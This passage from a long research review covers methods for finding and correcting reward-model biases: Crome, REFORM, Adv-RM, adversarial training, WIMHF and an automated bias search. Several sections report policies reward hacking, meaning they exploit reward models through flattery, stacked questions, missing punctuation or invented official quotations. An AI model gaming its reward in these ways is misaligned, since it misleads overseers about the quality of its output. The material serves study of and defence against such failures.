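Here the error is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones, c is a constant, and R is the total size of all but the few largest true weights. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside the logarithm, so with k = 5, increasing that number from 100 to 10,000 raises the square-root term by only about 41%.

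The proof doesn't use the neutral pairs. It assumes that each rewrite flips one quality attribute and leaves every spurious attribute as it was. Flattery then cancels, and the pairs fit equally well whether its weight is 0 or 0.8. The theorem gets 0 by taking the set of weights with the smallest total size among those that fit the data. Crome's training has no such rule, and it also includes the original comparisons, in which flattery does predict the label. The theorem therefore shows that ideal quality pairs would not teach a reward model to reward flattery, but not that they would remove a reward for flattery learned elsewhere.

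The bound is also loose. Crome lists five attributes per question, and with k = 5 the constants in the proof are so large that a model with every weight at zero would satisfy the bound.

Real rewrites violate the cancellation assumption. Srivastava and colleagues concede in their discussion that changing a quality attribute can change spurious ones. When Gemini made the global warming answer more complete, it also made the answer longer, so training on that pair rewards length along with completeness. This is one reason Crome builds ties from rewrites as well as from original answers. When the complete answer and the shorter one are paired with an unrelated question, they are labeled a tie, which reduces the weight on length.

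The assumption about the true reward is harder to fix. If something outside the k attributes also makes answers better, it still counts as spurious under the theorem. Srivastava and colleagues call their guarantees indicative of how Crome might work. The ICLR version keeps a remark about the size of the error but drops the theorem and lists formal guarantees as future work.

### Where the outside knowledge comes from

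Labels alone cannot settle which attributes are spurious, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for data pooled from several sources, with no record of which source each example came from. They wanted a classifier to rely only on invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every source.

Their example has two yes-or-no features, which agree with the label 75% and 85% of the time. On one account, the first feature determines the label, with some noise, and the second follows the label, agreeing with it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. On the other account, the second feature determines the label, and the first follows the label, agreeing with it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. In an equal mix of the two sources, both accounts produce identical data.

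Lin and colleagues demonstrated the problem with coloured digits. A method that had to infer the sources reached 67% test accuracy when shape was the invariant feature, but only 18% when colour was. A method given the sources reached 66% with shape and 85% with colour.

Extra information can solve the problem if it meets two conditions. The invariant features must predict the label equally well in every part of the data, however the information divides it. For each spurious feature, there must be at least one division where the feature predicts the label better in some parts than in others. The information need not name the spurious feature. In one experiment, ZIN was trained to recognise smiles in photographs whose training labels were correlated with gender. It received seven other annotations, such as eyeglasses and blond hair, but not gender. Its accuracy in the worst test condition was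 67.3%, compared with 47.6% for ordinary training.

Crome gets its extra information from Gemini's general knowledge of what makes an answer good, and from the designers' rule that two irrelevant answers always tie. RRM has only the distinction between relevant and irrelevant answers. Crome therefore still depends on named attributes, but the attributes named are good qualities, and a model lists them after reading the question and two answers. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini's lists with five usually spurious attributes, including emoji and length, accuracy on RewardBench fell.

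### Virtues the list leaves out

If Gemini omits a quality attribute, no quality pair targets it. The ordinary comparisons may still give it some weight, but the ties pull that weight towards zero, as they do with flattery.

For example, in a linear model, a flattery weight of 0.8 means that raters chose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 69% of the time. Adding one flattery tie to the training data for every such comparison moves the best prediction halfway to 50%, which lowers the weight to about 0.4. The same calculation lowers the weight on a warning about a dangerous drug interaction from 0.4 to 0.2. Quality pairs push that weight back up if the warning is on Gemini's list. Otherwise, it stays halved, like the weight on flattery.

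For some virtues, the tie label is wrong. An answer that insults the user or explains how to build a bomb is worse than one that does neither, even if both are irrelevant to the question. RRM's framework has this problem by definition, because it classifies as an artefact anything that makes an answer attractive regardless of the prompt. Crome's filter does not help, since it keeps the ties where the original reward model scored one answer clearly higher, and that answer may in fact have been better. A neural network could avoid the damage by treating irrelevant answers separately, as in the formula with relevance above, but it would then also keep rewarding flattery.

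This is an inference from simple models, and the experimental evidence is mixed. If the ties weakened a general aversion to harmful answers, safety scores should fall. In the pairwise Gemma experiment, RRM scored 2.8 points lower on safety than the ordinary model, but in the Bradley-Terry version it scored 3.8 points higher. Crome scored far higher on safety than either, though its quality pairs may have compensated for any harm from the ties.

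On RewardBench 2, a newer test, Crome had the best overall score but did slightly worse than the ordinary model on maths and on following precise instructions. A list of five broad qualities could easily leave out obeying an exact instruction. However, Crome was behind by only four of 183 maths questions and three of 160 instruction questions. RRM, which also uses ties, beat the ordinary model on both, so the ties don't obviously explain Crome's lower scores.

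A direct test would measure how much a virtue missing from Gemini's lists, such as not inventing sources, raises the reward model's score after training with and without the ties. Srivastava and colleagues trained models both ways but compared them only on RewardBench and reWordBench, neither of which isolates such a virtue.

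## Failure examples found without naming an attribute: REFORM

Crome's tied pairs don't require a list of spurious attributes, but its other pairs still depend on a list of good qualities. REFORM uses neither list. It searches for answers that a particular reward model scores wrongly, then adds them to the training data with the correct labels. Pathmanathan and Huang introduced the method in July 2025 and presented a revised version, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026), at ACL, a leading language processing conference.

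### Searching with the reward model's own scores

REFORM looks for good answers that score below a bad answer to the same prompt, and for bad answers that score above a good one.

To find underrated good answers, it starts with a policy trained on the preference data, which mostly writes answers of the kind people preferred. At each step the policy proposes its five likeliest next tokens. The reward model scores the answer as it would stand with each of them, and the search favours the lowest score:

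next token = argmin over v of [ r(x, y + v) − α log π(v | x, y) ]

Here y is the answer so far and π(v | x, y) is the probability the policy gives to token v. The second term penalizes unlikely tokens, which keeps the text readable, and α sets its strength. (The preprint has a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens, but a workshop version by Pathmanathan and Huang has the minus sign.) Reward models are trained on complete answers, so their scores for unfinished ones are only rough, but earlier work had found these scores usable.

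In the paper's illustration, a user asks for dangerous instructions and the policy begins a warning. Putting some of the warning's words in capitals lowers its score, although the answer is still a warning.

To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, REFORM uses a second policy, π⁻, trained on the same data with every label reversed. This policy generates the kind of answer people rejected, and the search picks the token with the highest r + α log π⁻.

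REFORM runs both searches on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, because earlier work by Pathmanathan and colleagues had found that such pairs influence a reward model most. These are the pairs with the widest gap between winner and loser. If y₊ is the original winner, y₋ the loser, and y′₊ and y′₋ the new variants, a filter keeps only those that reverse the order:

keep y′₊ if r(x, y′₊) < r(x, y₋)

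keep y′₋ if r(x, y′₋) > r(x, y₊)

A variant therefore has to cross the whole gap, so only large errors are kept. In the new pairs, y′₊ is preferred to y₋, and y₊ is preferred to y′₋. REFORM then trains a new reward model from scratch on both the old and new pairs.

The linear example from the first section shows how this can correct an unnamed bias. The weights were 1.0 on accuracy, 0.6 on length and 0.8 on flattery. Suppose the winner of a training pair is accurate, short and flattering, with a score of 1.8, and the loser is answer B, which flatters and gets half the facts wrong, with a score of 1.3. The search for low scores removes the winner's flattery and arrives at answer A, which scores 1.0. This happens without anyone naming flattery or telling a language model to remove it. The filter keeps A because it scores below B, and the new pair ranks A above B. A differs from B by +0.5 in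 accuracy and −1 in flattery, so a training step on this pair lowers the flattery weight and raises the accuracy weight by half as much.

### Who decides that a variant is still good?

The search minimises the total score, so it favours removing a good quality as much as removing a bias. For example, if the reward model gives weight to a warning about a drug interaction, dropping the warning lowers the score. The only safeguard is that the policy tends not to rank harmful or careless continuations among its five most likely tokens. When this safeguard fails, the reward model correctly gives the variant a low score, but the filter keeps the variant for that reason. Training then teaches the reward model to rank the variant above an answer that may be better.

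Pathmanathan and Huang tested how often variants stay in their class by asking Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to rate the variants' harmfulness and comparing the ratings with those of the original answers. This check would not detect a factual error or a missing caveat. They also used it only to evaluate the search. They added the training pairs without further review to save labelling costs, though the method would allow people to check them first.

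The classes "preferred" and "rejected" are relative. In one of the paper's examples, both answers help with the crime the user describes, so a variant of the preferred answer can at best be less bad than the rejected one.

### Results on two safety datasets

The experiments used two human preference datasets: Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data (HH), with 42,537 training pairs, and PKU BeaverTails, with 75,077 (one table gives 73,907). The main reward models and policies were built on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The later versions add reward models built on Qwen 2.5 14B.

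Pathmanathan and Huang compared the search with two ways of prompting a large language model for variants. In the first, they asked for a random change to the answer. In the second, they named an attribute that might explain the reward model's preference and asked for a change in that attribute alone. Both methods found overrated bad answers but largely failed to find underrated good ones, which REFORM did well at finding.

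This comparison is weaker evidence against naming attributes than it looks. The attribute prompt came from a method for explaining reward models and is an instruction to make the better answer worse. A lower score for the resulting variant is therefore often correct, so the variant does not count as a failure. The prompts were also tried once per answer, whereas REFORM queries the reward model five times for every token. The comparison shows the advantage of searching with the reward model's scores, but a search that used both scores and attribute names might do as well as REFORM or better.

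REFORM covered overrated bad answers less well. Pathmanathan and Huang report that they found more of them by considering ten or more tokens at each step, but this made the text less readable, so they stayed with five. The reversed labels may be part of the problem. If raters tended to choose flattering answers, a policy trained on reversed labels learns to be blunt, so it is especially unlikely to write the flattering falsehoods that the reward model overrates.

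For the robustness tests, Llama 3 70B altered good answers in four ways: padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful words and misspelling them. The measure was how far the reward model's rate of correct choices fell, as a percentage of its original value. REFORM reduced this loss on average, though capitalisation was an exception. The ACL version puts the average improvement at 35% to 45%. REFORM also did better on average than RRM, with far less data. RRM made the training set eight times as large, and REFORM added 10%. (That 10% is exactly two variants for every selected pair, which would require every search to succeed, so it is probably an upper limit.)

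The search was not told to look for any of the four alterations. The result therefore supports the view, as RRM's experiment with a planted phrase did, that preference data can correct a weakness nobody named to the training procedure. However, the published formula alters only the good answer in each test pair, so it measures whether the reward model still recognises a good answer in an odd form. It does not test for bad answers with inflated scores, which are the ones a policy learns to exploit.

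Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. These drops amount to about three and nine answers out of 512 and could be chance. Retraining from scratch was necessary. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the finished BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone, accuracy dropped to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised it only to 52.3%.

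Pathmanathan and Huang also used the corrected reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, to train a policy by reinforcement learning, and to label pairs for training a policy directly on preferences. The resulting answers were about as readable as before and slightly less harmful, with small changes in diversity in both directions. These tests show that the correction did no obvious damage, but they could hardly show more. As the researchers explain, a policy held close to its starting point rarely writes the unusual text that the search produces. The reinforcement learning run also stopped early, before heavy optimisation could expose any remaining weaknesses.

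### What giving up names costs

REFORM does not contradict the first claim of the argument, because its pairs, like Crome's ties, are not targeted. But it shows that the claim implies little about preference data in general, since a developer can correct a reward model with pairs built from the model's own mistakes, without a list of attributes from a designer or a language model.

The developer does not learn what the correction was. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the method finds "examples of failures not the reasons for the failures" and that finding the reasons would need a separate analysis. Sometimes the examples are enough to identify a weakness. With Qwen, but not with Mistral, the search produced answers that exploited a weakness in handling several languages, which the researchers could then name. Other examples are harder to interpret, such as a factual answer about an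 illegal drug that scored −19.6 with the original reward model and 6.1 after the correction. The original model may have penalised the topic, but one answer is not enough to show that. The two scores are also not on a common scale, because Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores.

Bad corrections are also difficult to notice without a description of the failures. Someone who knows that a set of pairs is about length can check whether the rewrites dropped any warnings, but with several thousand assorted failures there is no obvious thing to check. Searches that return their findings in words avoid this problem, though they find only what a language model can describe.

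The search also depends on the preference data. Both policies learned from the same comparisons as the reward model, and those comparisons determine which answers count as good. If raters consistently preferred a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know", the first policy will write confident falsehoods, the reward model will score them highly, and REFORM will not detect a failure. The method can find where a reward model departs from its data, but it has no independent way to find errors in the data. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim universal robustness, and suggest that any guarantee would have to come from methods that work on the model's internal representations.

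### Training a policy to find the failures

This approach of finding a model's mistakes and training on them is called *adversarial training*. Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searches more widely than REFORM because it uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to produce overrated answers. It replaces the human label with disagreement between two reward models. The policy gets the most reward when the target model scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers and the second model scores it very low.

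The search found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another tolerated nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that these answers were worse than ordinary ones in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. A designer might have predicted one of these weaknesses, but probably not all three and which model had each.

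Adding about 1,000 such answers as the rejected answers in preference pairs, and repeating the process once, let policies improve for two to three times as many training steps before their quality fell. Adding more examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too alike. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded, which shows only that the reward model had become robust to that search. If both reward models overrate flattery, Adv-RM won't find the error, because it looks for answers on which they disagree. The procedure takes about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

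In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured how far such training protects against failures of another kind. They trained reward models against one type of manipulation and tested them on others. The table below shows how often each manipulation succeeded, in percent, so lower is better. In the first three columns, a manipulation succeeded if a program raised a rejected answer's score above the preferred answer's within 512 rounds of editing. In the last column, it succeeded if inserting an unrelated sentence raised a good answer's score.

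| Trained against | Spelling and word edits | Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Spelling and word edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Guided token swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
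| Several types combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Every row improves on the first in every column, so some protection carries over, but it is often slight. Paraphrase training, which helped Wu and colleagues on other alterations, hardly helps here. Even the combined training barely lowers the success rate of swaps suggested by a language model, although the attacker needs more edits. Still, a judge model preferred policies trained with the reward model from the combined training in about 46% of comparisons, and policies trained with the ordinary reward model in 39% to 43%. The rest were ties.

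In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also train a policy to exploit a reward model, but they use the policy's answers to train a detector that identifies exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, which suggests that different failures can produce similar internal activity even when nobody has described what they share.

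Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether corrected failures stay corrected, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a policy to act as a clinical counsellor while a language model flagged answers showing habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as opening with "Okay" or stacking several questions. They built about 15,000 corrective pairs from the flagged answers, added them to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy trained on the corrected model exploited mostly new habits, and its reward again kept rising while its quality on an outside benchmark rose and then fell.

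We would expect that if the pairs had fixed the failures they covered and left others in place. However, the result comes from a single domain, and a second run on the original reward model might also have produced some new habits. When Baldo and colleagues trained on whole conversations with the original model, the habits were partly the same as before. They prefer to keep watching for new habits and penalize each one during policy training, which works only after the policy has started to show it.

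## Reading attributes off existing preference data: What's In My Human Feedback?

Movva and colleagues' method, WIMHF (What's In My Human Feedback?), describes in words what people seem to have preferred in a dataset, without anyone having to list the attributes first. REFORM, by contrast, finds failures but doesn't describe them. WIMHF needs only the pairs of answers and their labels, not a trained reward model.

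### Finding the differences that recur

WIMHF first uses a language model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result contains information about how the two answers differ, but no single number in it corresponds to a recognisable attribute such as length or flattery.

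A sparse autoencoder makes such lists easier to interpret. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few of the numbers in that layer can be nonzero for any one input. If e is the difference between two embeddings, the network's reconstruction of it is

ê = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Here b and the 32 directions d are the same for every pair, while the numbers z, called features, vary. Training minimises the squared distance between e and ê while allowing an average of about four nonzero features per pair.

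Because the network has so few features, it does best by learning differences that recur across thousands of pairs, such as one answer using bullet points and the other not. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of the attribute. The network learns these features without using the preference labels.

To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and writes a short description of what distinguishes the answers. GPT-5 mini then marks which answer in each of 300 other pairs better fits the description. Movva and colleagues keep a description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with only 4.9 for principal components, the standard way of finding the main directions of variation. The average correlation for the autoencoder's features was 0.33, so many descriptions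 fit loosely, and Movva and colleagues recommend treating them as starting points.

The last step is a regression for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where ℓ is the difference in word count. From this they calculate how much an answer's predicted chance of winning changes when it has more of the attribute than its rival, with length held constant.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

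Movva and colleagues call a preference about an attribute measurable if the attribute varies between the two answers in a pair, and expressed if it also predicts which answer people chose. Finding the measurable preferences takes no labels, so a developer can check which preferences are measurable in a dataset before paying for labels.

As the first section explained, a dataset cannot measure a preference between secular and traditional answers if both answers in every pair are of the same kind. WIMHF's autoencoder also cannot learn such an attribute, because the attribute roughly cancels when WIMHF subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's.

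This happens often in practice. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in the values they preferred in chatbot answers. They then had 21 language models write sets of four answers to the same everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer leaning towards traditional values. Chat models trained on pairs sampled this way barely learned to favour such values, even when a judge model consistently chose the more traditional answer.

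The remedy was to ask one model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", an instruction that mentions neither tradition nor religion. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and fine-tuning on pairs made this way generally succeeded. A designer can therefore make an attribute measurable by naming only the broad category it belongs to, though asking for diverse values is unlikely to produce answers that differ in how often they invent sources.

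Variation in two attributes is not enough to separate their effects if they always vary together. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) formally states that separating the effects of attributes without further assumptions requires every combination of them to have some chance of appearing in the data. If every flattering answer about stale bread were also the longer one, the autoencoder would probably learn a single feature for both, and GPT-5 might describe it as length.

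### What the datasets contained

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven public datasets. In data from LMArena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points with length held constant. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the refusals were usually justified and the other answer often contained harmful or sexual content. In Anthropic's HH data, however, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points, so a developer who mixes the two datasets is training on contradictory signals.

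WIMHF also rediscovered several of the biases that Bharadwaj and colleagues had listed in advance, including length, list formatting, and general answers that lack specifics. In Community Alignment, the dataset Zhang and colleagues built with more varied sampling, writing prose instead of a list lowered the win rate by 48 points. But none of the published features is plainly about agreeing with a user who is wrong, although one from Reddit data includes not challenging a question's premise. One likely reason is that WIMHF embeds the answers without the prompt, and whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the user said.

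Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. WIMHF never used these explanations, so they could serve as a check on its features. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. GPT-5 ignored the direction of the preference, so an explanation praising an answer's list would match a feature for prose. The test therefore shows that the features concern things annotators noticed, but not that WIMHF correctly identified what they liked.

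Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier alternative, has a language model read the pairs and propose principles directly. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. The earlier method also missed the preference for unsafe answers in LMArena.

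### The unexplained third

Movva and colleagues tested how much the features leave out by using them to predict the labels and comparing the results with those of a reward model trained on the same data. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well predictions rank the pairs. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The last column gives the features' gain over guessing as a share of the reward model's gain.

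| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

Across these five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, and the average share was 67%. Missing features are only one of several causes of the gap, so these results don't show that a third of what people care about remains unnamed.

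A linear classifier that used the full embedding differences reached 77% of the reward model's gain. So only about 10 of the missing 33 points were lost when the autoencoder reduced 1,536 numbers to 32. The full-embedding classifier was missing the other 23 too, either because the embeddings lacked the information or because a linear classifier could not use it. For example, a joke may be welcome in reply to one question and not another, and a classifier that gives jokes a single weight can't represent that. When Movva and colleagues let the prompt interact with the answers on HH, the embedding classifier's AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

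In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied the same method to the choices of three judge models and found a larger gap. The autoencoder's features predicted these choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. Features from a small neural network that was trained on the choices and also given the prompt reached 0.81 to 0.84. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the difference to nonlinearity, but the network's access to the prompt may account for some of it. At most 6 of the network's 32 features had a description that passed the test, compared with 18 of the autoencoder's. Much of what drives a preference may therefore be predictable but hard to put into words.

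The 67% may also overstate how much the named attributes explain, because the prediction seems to use all 32 features, and on average about 12 of them have no accepted description.

A high AUC also does not show that the list of attributes is complete. WIMHF found 24 distinct attributes in Community Alignment with 32 features and 72 with 128. Across the datasets, the larger autoencoders did not predict labels any better, so Movva and colleagues kept the smaller one. But an attribute that appears in one pair in a thousand hardly affects the AUC, and a policy trained against the reward could still learn to exploit that attribute.

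Sparse autoencoders are especially likely to miss rare attributes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the designs, including the two that WIMHF combines, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. WIMHF has the same underlying problem, because a rare attribute contributes little to the reconstruction error that training minimises. The percentages don't carry over, though, because WIMHF looks for far fewer features in much longer lists of numbers.

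WIMHF leaves out correctness by design. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness might dominate the labels on those questions and embeddings are unlikely to encode it. In the three-attribute example from the first section, WIMHF could plausibly find length and flattery but would have trouble finding accuracy, the only one of the three that should affect the reward.

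### From a description to a correction

Movva and colleagues corrected the LMArena data by swapping the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal won. A reward model trained on the original data got 8.9% of the safety questions on RewardBench 2 right, where guessing would give 25%. A model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% right, and accuracy on other kinds of question did not change significantly.

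The answers in each pair came from different chatbots and differed in many ways, so these were not targeted pairs. The correction needed a named attribute, but only to decide which existing labels to change. It also needed a judgement that the refusals were right, because the regression shows that voters disliked refusals and could have given the same 31 points if the refusals had been needless.

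A feature's description can also suggest the wrong correction. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In the examples, people had asked for help with formal outfits or building a website, and the losing answers lectured them on renting clothes or choosing a green web host. Annotators seem to have disliked the irrelevance of this advice rather than its concern for the environment. A reward model trained on these pairs might still learn to penalise sustainability, even when a user asks about it. Neutral pairs that varied only sustainability on the same prompts would be a poor remedy, because they would teach the model to ignore a digression that annotators had good reason to dislike.

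Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts and often worse than simpler tools for acting on known ones. They cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using autoencoder features did not outperform those using the language model's original activations. Once a feature has a name, a language model can label the attribute directly, so autoencoder errors matter less. Movva and colleagues used such labels to compare preferences across datasets, but they chose the pairs for the LMArena correction by the autoencoder's feature values. Direct labelling might have selected better pairs.

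WIMHF's regressions show correlations in a dataset, which a model trained on it may or may not learn. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether a model learns such correlations, using a related method. They applied a sparse autoencoder to a language model's internal activations to find groups of features that differed between preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, a public dataset. They then trained the model on the pairs and measured how its answers changed. The differences in the data accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R² = 0.9). For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%.

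The method showed that some Dolci pairs taught compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on safety. Examining prompts separately also revealed sycophancy, which is hard to detect from the answers alone. After training, the model more readily accepted users' speculative ideas about physics.

### How far this answers the argument

WIMHF shows that a designer doesn't have to name attributes in advance. GPT-5 named them after the data existed, by reading pairs that the autoencoder had selected. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand as the answer to their question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Refusal and sustainability are unknown only in this sense. For example, a designer writing a fixed list of biases might not have thought to check whether sustainability lost votes on questions about clothes.

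WIMHF's weaker point is that it can name only attributes that varied between the answers in the data, which language models (or, on Reddit, people) wrote. Training a policy against the reward then produces new kinds of answers, and the reward model scores these too, even if no preference pair covered them. For example, Adv-RM found that one leading reward model overrated answers without punctuation. Chatbots almost always punctuate, so a method that reads only their ordinary answers would probably have missed this. Finding such a weakness requires writing new answers and testing how a trained reward model scores them.

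## A language model searches for a reward model's biases

Language models can write such new answers and test them without a person choosing what to look for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built a search that does this in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. One language model takes in scored answers and proposes attributes that might raise the reward model's scores. Other models rewrite answers to test each proposal, and the search revises the best proposals over several rounds. Like WIMHF, it produces a list of attributes described in words, but the list can include attributes that ordinary answers never have. Wang and colleagues had also tried sparse autoencoders, WIMHF's main tool, and found them less fruitful for finding biases.

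### When does a preference count as a bias?

An automatic search needs a rule for telling a bias from a legitimate preference. Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias if the reward model favours it and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavours it.

To test an attribute A, a language model rewrites an answer y to add it, which gives y′. Over many prompts x, the search then computes

R(A) = average of r(x, y′) − r(x, y)

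J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers y′ to y

and A is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5.

A simpler definition would compare the average reward of answers that have the attribute with the average for answers that lack it. Wang and colleagues rejected this definition because an attribute may be too rare in sampled answers to measure this way. The comparison would also credit the attribute with the effects of other features that tend to occur with it.

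The rule uses only the direction of each model's preference, so it misses some errors. In the experiments, one candidate attribute, ending an answer with "Hope this helps!", raised the reward by 0.92 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that means a 72% chance of beating the same answer without the phrase. The judge had no preference, at exactly 50%. The phrase is clearly a spurious attribute, but it doesn't count as a bias under this rule because the judge would have to prefer answers without it.

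Good attributes that a reward model undervalues are also hard to find. If a reward model gives a warning about a dangerous drug interaction a weight of 0.4 when it should be 2, both models still favour the warning, so the rule detects no disagreement. Wang and colleagues note that the set-up works for any two models, so a developer could swap their roles and look for attributes that the judge favours and the reward model penalises. That would reveal a negative weight on the warning, but not a positive weight that is too small.

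### How the search works

Wang and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 20 topics, such as debugging Python code, interpreting dreams and asking for confirmation of a conspiracy theory. Each topic has its own search, which starts from machine-written user prompts. Six open models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen 2.5 72B, answer these prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.

A language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that distinguish them. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores at this step, so the answers the reward model scored highest appear to have scored lowest. They ask the language model what these answers have in common, which leads it to look for flaws.

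The search keeps 64 proposals and tests each on 16 prompts. It discards up to 40% of them for a low R(A), but none that the reward model favours, and up to 30% for a high J(A), but none that the judge disfavours. It then picks 16 of the rest, starting with the Pareto frontier, which consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. If it needs more, it takes the frontier of the remaining candidates, and repeats this until it has 16.

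A language model then writes four variations of each surviving description, using that description's history and the other surviving descriptions. The search tests the variations against the originals on 32 new prompts. After four rounds, it has tried about 320 descriptions and keeps at most ten.

To test whether revision helps, Wang and colleagues compared it with a single round that tested 320 initial proposals. They scored each method by adding up the strengths of the biases it found, discounting descriptions that resembled one another. The version with the most rounds scored highest and the single round scored lowest. But they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced anything to compare, so they call for more runs before drawing firm conclusions.

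In the final test, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each rewrite about 250 answers per candidate. Wang and colleagues count an effect as significant if, after correcting for the number of candidates, it holds for at least two of the three rewriters. They apply this test to the reward model and the judge separately.

### Ten biases in a leading reward model

The search targeted Skywork-V2-8B, one of the strongest open reward models, and produced 17 candidate biases from seven of the 20 topics. Ten of these, from five topics, were significant for both models. The table gives averages over the three rewriters.

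| What the rewrite adds | Topic | Gain in reward | Judge prefers the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.82 | 21% |
| Technical terms explained in brackets | AI consciousness | 1.72 | 34% |
| A checklist for reporting the behaviour to a platform or the police | Unethical behaviour | 1.47 | 20% |
| An opening claim to be objective and politically unbiased | Politics | 1.27 | 39% |
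| A quotation from a named official or agency, with no citation | Made-up events | 1.21 | 13% |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | 1.21 | 33% |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behaviour | 1.19 | 34% |
| Triple spaces between words | Politics | 1.16 | 2% |
| A claim to learn continuously | AI consciousness | 0.79 | 12% |
| Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | 0.56 | 22% |

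Few designers would have listed these biases, though some are special cases of familiar problems. The quotations, for instance, are hallucinations. In one example, a user asks whether a newspaper corrected a poll. The original answer says it can't provide that information, and the rewrite adds that the editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", said "That's false." Praising a conspiracy theorist's vigilance is a form of sycophancy, which WIMHF had trouble detecting.

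Two of the ten candidates have weaker support: the advice to gather evidence and the mistakes that get people caught. For both, Claude Haiku's rewrites raised the reward, but the judge also slightly preferred them. The judge liked Grok's rewrites less, but they had no clear effect on the reward. Only GPT-5 mini's rewrites both raised the reward and were liked less by the judge. The two candidates pass because each effect held for two rewriters, though not the same two.

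Two models given the same few words can evidently make quite different edits. For a candidate from the TikTok topic, about long bullet points, reward rose by 6.37 when GPT-5 mini made the change and by 0.27 when Claude Haiku did. The candidate failed the significance test for the reward model.

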